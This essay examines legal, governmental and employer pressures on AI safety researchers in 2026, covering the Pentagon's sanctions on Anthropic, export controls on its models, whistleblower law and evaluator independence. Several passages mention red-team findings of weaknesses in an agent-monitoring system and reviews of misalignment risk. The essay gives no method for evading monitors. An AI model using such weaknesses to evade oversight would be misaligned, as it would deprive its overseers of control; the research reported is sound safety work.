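Ferguson's opinions are another reason for concern. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that he accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. An official who sees warnings about AI as a sales tactic might see METR's warnings the same way. But Ferguson has also said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, which is close to what many safety researchers think. In 2025, a judge blocked his agency's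 demand to Media Matters because it was probably retaliation, but nobody has produced similar evidence about METR.

METR has kept publishing criticism. On 20 October it released a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the danger from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to pose much danger, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two days later it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. On 5 November METR released a second review of Anthropic's report, covering the risks of automating AI research. METR had probably begun much of this work before the end of September,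 so it is weak evidence of which subjects the staff will choose next year.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's harshest measures against a frontier lab began with a contract dispute. The military had been using Anthropic's models in classified systems, and early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which backed Daniel Bernstein's encryption lawsuit, estimates that the designation could have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars.

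Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but did not think a supplier should decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. A customer that dislikes a contract can buy from another supplier, but the Pentagon did much more than that. More than 30 former defence officials and technology policy experts, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to Congress that the law the Pentagon had used was meant to stop foreign adversaries from infiltrating the military's suppliers.

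Anthropic sued in March. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public. The injunction blocked only some of the sanctions, although EFF writes that it stopped them from taking effect. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts. Neither court had yet decided the whole case.

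Dozens of scientists and researchers at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes their technical argument that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". The researchers added that such uses could be limited in various ways, but that some limits had to exist. They also warned that the designation would harm public debate about the risks and benefits of AI.

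The brief is probably the best example since 2025 of AI researchers defending people outside their own company. The signatories took some risk, since OpenAI and Google also want government contracts. They had the scarce skills that Belfield thought gave AI workers leverage over their employers, and it helped that many of their colleagues shared their position.

The designation punished an employer but did not forbid any researcher to study or publish anything. Its indirect effects are harder to judge. A university laboratory with a Pentagon contract might have had to stop using Anthropic's models. Managers at other AI labs learned that refusing a military request on safety grounds could be very expensive, and they may now listen less to staff who recommend it. The case resembles Oppenheimer's in that officials misused a security procedure to deal with unwelcome advice, but Anthropic had the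 money and legal standing to go to court within days.

### Two models taken offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models. Blocking access from abroad would not have been enough, because many foreign nationals live in the United States, so Anthropic shut down both models for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that they came back on 1 July, 19 days later.

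This order directly restricted researchers. According to EFF, the ban covered all foreign nationals, which would include the many immigrants on Anthropic's own staff. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens inside the United States. It could therefore have been illegal for an immigrant researcher at Anthropic to test a model that their own colleagues had built.

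Outside researchers of every nationality also lost access, because the company had closed the models to the public. Those partway through studies of Fable 5's behavior had to wait or switch to another model. Cybersecurity experts and executives complained in an open letter that the order kept defenders from using the best tools to find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

Officials said they feared people would use the models to find and exploit software flaws. EFF doubts the danger was exceptional, but its case is weaker here than on the Pentagon's sanctions. Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model family's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend.

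EFF is more convincing when it says that the government singled out one company. Other companies had models with similar hacking abilities but faced only a voluntary testing scheme. EFF leaves open whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic again or simply chose a bad security measure. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. If the government has to act in such an emergency, it could exempt researchers it has already vetted, including foreign ones. Such an exemption would have protected most of the safety work in this case without giving criminals access.

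### Secret tests

The voluntary scheme dates from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Companies can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before releasing it widely. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. According to Budd's letter, the order tells the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what a model can do in cyberattacks. The three agencies also decide how capable a model must be before the process applies. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

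Outsiders know little about the federal framework for testing AI models. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details remained confidential. The federal task force that tests models for national security risks has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration still would not explain the framework. Lawfare argues that it has become a licensing system in practice. For example, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

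The government could publish what kinds of ability it measures, what score triggers a restriction and which models it has assessed without revealing its test questions. Examiners have good reasons to keep the questions secret. A company that knows them can train its model to pass, which is why private test sets are normal in AI research, and a detailed test of hacking skills can show attackers what to try.

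Secrecy on this scale deprives researchers of information but leaves them free to speak. They can still test released models and publish the results, but they cannot tell whether the government found the same danger, missed it, or found it and let the company go ahead. A researcher who accepts a security clearance to find out may then be unable to criticize the decision in public, as some of Nixon's science advisers discovered. The rules the NSA was reportedly considering in December for AI cryptography would go further by restricting the research itself.

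### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has put fewer obstacles in researchers' way. Its institute still publishes, and in December 2025 it released a long report on trends it had found in two years of testing. The government has also started to remove a legal barrier to testing. Making an image of child abuse was a crime even for people trying to prevent such images, so in November 2025 ministers proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce them. The institute's main weakness is that no law establishes it. A future minister could change its remit as easily as ministers changed its name in 2025, and labs can stop cooperating at any time.

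The European Union's AI Act gives outside experts a formal role through an independent scientific panel, which can send the European Commission an official alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk. Companies that signed the Commission's 2025 code of practice also agreed, with some exceptions, to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models. It is too early to say how well these rules work. The Commission chooses the panel's members and could pick people who rarely disagree with it, but their legal right to send alerts still puts them in a better position than experts who must wait to be consulted.

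China restricts its AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek could not travel freely because its parent company was holding their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving the country during a review of the sale.

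All three reports concern people with valuable commercial knowledge, and none shows China targeting safety researchers for their opinions. But the people who understand the most capable Chinese models are often the ones whose travel the state restricts, which also keeps them away from foreign meetings on safety. Some contact continues inside China. In July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai and jointly called for international work to keep advanced AI under human control. Foreigners at such meetings face the same difficulty as the Western scientists at Pugwash. They can check a Chinese colleague's technical argument, but they can learn very little from that colleague's silence about a Chinese lab's mistakes.

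### Money and access from governments

Governments have also helped this research in ways that AI safety organisations could not easily have managed themselves. In July 2025 the British institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The partners included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so some of the support came from companies. The institute also helps fund METR.

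Even the Trump administration, which disliked the word "safety", endorsed some of the work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a federal programme on interpretability (finding out how models work inside), methods for controlling AI systems, and ways to make them harder to trick. It also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The plan did not itself fund this work, and CAISI stayed small. But researchers in these subjects could apply for federal money without hiding what their projects were about, unlike Soviet geneticists, who had to give their work a false label.

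Access to models may matter more than money. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted similar terms in 2024. Testers need these versions because they may be unable to measure a model's dangerous knowledge if it refuses dangerous requests. Few academics could get them by asking. The researchers with the best access in June 2026 were therefore the government researchers whom officials told to stop publishing.

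### Limits from employers

For most AI safety researchers, a manager is much more likely than a government official to block publication. A lab decides which projects get computing power, which results it releases and what staff may say about unreleased models. It can have good reasons for restrictions, such as keeping a method for making weapons secret, but it can also use the same powers to avoid embarrassment.

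Outside evaluators run into these limits too. In its October review, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned that worse evidence existed but not what it was. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the examples and publish that conclusion.

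Several researchers left the labs in 2026 and criticized them. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter, writing of having repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

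A resignation does not prove that an employer silenced anyone, since people also leave because they have lost an argument. Some who stay speak bluntly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent while working there. But former employees can say things about a company's decisions that current ones usually don't, and their accounts are some of the only evidence outsiders get. Whistleblower laws protect only some of these disclosures.

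Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in 2025 over pressure on his team. According to Wired, he told colleagues that the economic research team was increasingly being pushed to act as the company's advocate as well as do rigorous analysis. The dispute concerned research on jobs rather than dangerous models, but such pressure would affect a safety team in the same way if its findings might delay a product.

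OpenAI also went after outside critics. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing it, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home one evening, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another watchdog group, said insurers then refused to cover it.

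OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly backing its critics, and Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit, so the company had some reason to ask about funding. It had much less reason to ask for Calvin's conversations with legislators about a state law. Such a demand costs and worries a nonprofit with a handful of employees about as much whether it comes from the FTC or from a company's lawyers. Private litigants also rely on courts to enforce their demands, so the state was involved here too, though no official had chosen the targets.

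Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas and wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so. The following February, OpenAI disbanded his team and made him its "chief futurist". Nobody has shown that this was connected to his criticism.

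## Legal protections and career choices for AI safety researchers

American employees who criticize their company in public have little legal protection. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks the signers feared came from conduct that was still legal. Lawmakers have only partly fixed this problem.

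### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting a danger or using contracts to stop them from doing so. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most other staff. Covered employees may report to a manager, a colleague with power to fix the problem, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

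The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk" or that the company has broken SB 53. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The second ground also covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 bans.

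The European Union's AI Act relies on an older whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees and job applicants. They can report inside the company or to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has an online channel for reports. They can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. If the employer punishes them for reporting, it has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive only protects people who report a breach of the law, and it does not cover classified information. An employee in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but probably could not use the directive against an American employer in an American court.

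The United States has no equivalent federal law. The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a responsible manager. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. People who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department didn't decide within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back with double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

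The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The added condition about the employer's response is the problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that a company could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, to argue that the employee had no protection. They support the bill but want it to drop this wording, cover reports of state-law violations, and stop employers from retaliating through an employee's visa.

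Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by early December.

### The First Amendment and security clearances

The First Amendment gives private researchers strong protection against the government. If they discover a danger by testing a public model, officials can rarely stop them from publishing the finding or punish them for it, although nuclear weapon design and some export-controlled technology are exceptions. Journalists have similar protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a broadcaster could air an illegally recorded conversation about a public issue because it had played no part in the recording. A person who leaks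 a lab's documents does not have this protection, and the lab can sue them.

Researchers with clearances have much weaker rights, because they accept limits on their speech in exchange for access to classified information. Every clearance holder promises never to reveal classified material. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing for prepublication review, even after they leave the job.

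Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, broke his promise to submit his writing for review when he published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Snepp had to give the government everything he earned from it. Reviewers may remove only classified material, and authors can challenge them in court, but judges usually defer to the agency about what is secret. A review that takes a few months may also make a warning about an AI model useless.

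The loss of a security clearance is hard to contest. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, mainly because of criminal convictions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgment about Egan was right. A review like this would have let Oppenheimer challenge how his hearing was conducted, but not the conclusion that he was a security risk.

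Federal law forbids agencies to revoke a security clearance in reprisal for a lawful disclosure. The employee can complain to an inspector general, and a panel of inspectors general can later recommend that the agency restore the clearance, but the law does not let the employee take such a complaint to court. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so those who review these complaints may fear for their own jobs. Judges sometimes intervene on constitutional grounds, though few researchers could count on this. In December 2025, a judge provisionally blocked the revocation of a clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, because it was probably retaliation.

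### One finding, four employers

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds that a model gives beginners real help in making a dangerous pathogen, but the developer's safety report says it gives none. The researcher's options depend heavily on their employer.

| Employer | Telling the developer | Telling a regulator | Telling Congress | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in California | Protected for safety staff | Protected for safety staff | Probably protected, but SB 53 does not name Congress | Unprotected, and may breach a contract |
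| Evaluator under a confidentiality agreement | Expected | Little protection against the lab | Little protection, though a subpoena helps | Only what the agreement allows |
| University, using a public model | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| US government institute, with a clearance | Through official channels | Superiors, an inspector general or other authorised officials | Protected, but secrets only through authorised channels | Only unclassified findings, usually after review |

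A lab employee who reports a danger has a stronger case than SB 53's 50-death threshold suggests. A company safety report that wrongly denies the danger may be a misleading statement under SB 53, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. An engineer outside the safety team could report the suspected violation to the state under California's general whistleblower law. Neither law protects an employee who posts test results online. Someone who resigns can describe the danger in general terms, but an agreement to keep company secrets usually still applies after they leave.

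An outside evaluator may have evidence as good as an employee's but less protection. SB 53 covers only the developer's own employees. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill would also leave evaluators out, because the lab they want to report is not their employer. A 2016 law protects people from being sued for revealing trade secrets if they confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to an official or a lawyer, but it does not stop the lab from refusing to work with the evaluator again.

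The university researcher can tell anyone, though it would be sensible to leave out details that would help someone make the pathogen. The company might suspend the researcher's account for breaking its terms of use, and a foreign researcher might also worry about their visa. A professor who signed a confidentiality agreement to get special access is in much the same position as the evaluator.

The government researcher would normally report the finding to the developer as part of the job. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British institute stresses that evaluators need enough time to report results to labs before they release a model. But if an American agency classified the finding, the researcher could discuss it only with people authorised to know.

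Federal employees have more freedom than lab employees to warn journalists about a danger, as long as they disclose no classified material. The Whistleblower Protection Act can protect them if the danger is substantial and specific. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld that protection for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. But the Act does not protect disclosures that a statute forbids, and one statute makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorisation. A federal researcher who had tested an unreleased model under a confidential agreement would therefore take a serious risk by giving the results to a reporter.

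### Leaving a frontier lab or staying

Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, thinks researchers who put safety first should leave the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) argues that the labs' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it.

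The best reply, which Bengio partly concedes, is that insiders have far more information and resources than anyone outside. They can test a model before its release and object while managers can still change the plan. If the most worried people leave, less worried people will probably take their place. People who stay can also speak out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, important colleagues who stayed at the company agreed publicly that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

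But anyone at a lab can use the argument about replacements, however bad things get, and it can become an excuse. Bengio quotes Coxon on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe. Small compromises are also hard to notice from inside. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) wrote about safety-minded people working at AI companies when he joined Anthropic from a major funder of AI safety work. He says that he spoke only for himself but had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. This may have been courtesy, and he deserves credit for mentioning it, but readers cannot know what he would have written otherwise.

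Resigning can get a warning heard. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how public attention surged after Coxon's post and grew further when the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. Later resignations will probably get less coverage, and former employees' knowledge goes out of date within months.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, where he can expect to keep some access to the labs' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He doubts slowing down will get enough political support while outsiders can't see what is happening.

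Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, is suspicious of insiders who become public critics. He draws on a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, which says that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin were earning money from weapons makers around the time they publicly opposed missile defence. Matias thinks the public should ask how experts got their inside knowledge and who benefits from what they say. That is a good reason to ask experts to disclose their financial interests, but those interests do not make their technical claims wrong.

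For most researchers, whether to leave should depend on what they can do in their job. Someone who can delay a release or get a finding published has a strong reason to stay, while someone whose reports managers keep ignoring has much less reason, especially if the same research is possible elsewhere. Researchers would benefit from deciding in advance which broken promise or suppressed result would be enough to leave over, since unvested shares and friendships make that decision harder later.

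### Asking the government to set the pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company can easily dismiss one critic, but it would be very expensive to do the same to hundreds of scarce engineers. The letter also addresses a problem that no employee can solve by resigning. Benton notes that companies could face antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves to hold back, so they need legal cover from the government.

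The strongest objection is that the signatories were asking for help from a government that had forced Anthropic to take two models offline weeks earlier. Officials who can slow AI development can also decide who may study the models. Lawfare reports that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, has ruled out the obvious safeguard, a federal regulator outside the president's control.

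Without such a law, however, the companies set the pace themselves and officials influence them through private requests, as the NSA reportedly did with cryptography research. A statute could at least specify which capabilities trigger a restriction and give researchers an exemption and a right of appeal. The letter's supporters should insist on these terms, because officials will have little reason to add the terms once Congress has given them the power to impose restrictions.

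### Keeping evaluators independent

Many of these proposals depend on outsiders being able to check a lab's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security, October 2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations of its models will create meaningful oversight. That depends mostly on whether Anthropic can choose its evaluators, limit what they see, block what they publish or drop them after an unwelcome result.

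METR's early work shows how limited an evaluation can be. METR has said that nobody should regard its pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It ran them under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. METR's recent published criticism of Anthropic is a big improvement, but such criticism still depends on a company agreeing to give METR access.

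The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has called on labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that many of the forum's members share donors and staff with one another and with the AI industry. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the forum's independence standard overlooks recent employment at a lab and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He dismisses warnings about extinction as "crank claims", but readers who take those warnings seriously should worry about the same loopholes. Banning everyone who has worked at a lab would exclude many of the people who understand its systems. A waiting period and a ban on negotiating for a job during an evaluation would exclude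 far fewer.

Mixed funding would help if the funders had different interests, but five donors who all own shares in AI companies have the same conflict of interest. Government money adds variety but brings its own pressures. Matias wants stable, middle-class jobs for independent evaluators in government, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms, as other industries have. Mandatory audits could fund some of these jobs. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want such audits. But if each lab hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Enron's auditor earned about as much from consulting for the company as from checking its accounts. A public body could instead collect a fee from every lab and assign the auditors.

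Offices in several countries would protect an organisation against one government's visa rules or grant cuts. They would help less with access to models, since most of the leading labs are American and US export rules can stop those labs from showing a model to a foreign team. An American subpoena can also require an American organisation to hand over documents it keeps abroad. For a small nonprofit, a partnership with a foreign university would be cheaper and would probably give its staff most of the same benefit.

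Guaranteed publication rights look like the most worthwhile of these proposals. A lab and an evaluator could agree before testing begins that the evaluator may publish its conclusions after, say, 60 days. The lab could ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, with an outside referee to settle disputes, but it could not suppress an unfavourable conclusion. The contract should also let the evaluator report confidentially to regulators and Congress at any time. The contract can't force the lab to invite the evaluator back, and Bak-Coleman is right that the hope of future access can influence a current report. Only a law that requires labs to admit evaluators would fix that.

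A legal defence fund would help small groups answer subpoenas and let employees get advice before they disclose anything. The fund would have to exist before a dispute began, and it should not take money from the labs. It would be least useful to people who lose a clearance, because their lawyers can ask a court to do so little.

A government worried about spying may also prefer to exclude foreign researchers altogether. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026), a July article in Just Security, proposes risk-based personnel vetting so that American labs can protect national security and keep hiring the best researchers from abroad. Such vetting would be far better than the June order against Anthropic, which treated every foreign national as a risk, but it would still need limits. Examiners could reasonably ask about undisclosed payments from a foreign military, but not about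 a researcher's views on AI regulation. Rejected researchers should get written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the agency that rejected them. Congress would have to write that appeal into law, since after *Egan* the courts are unlikely to provide one.
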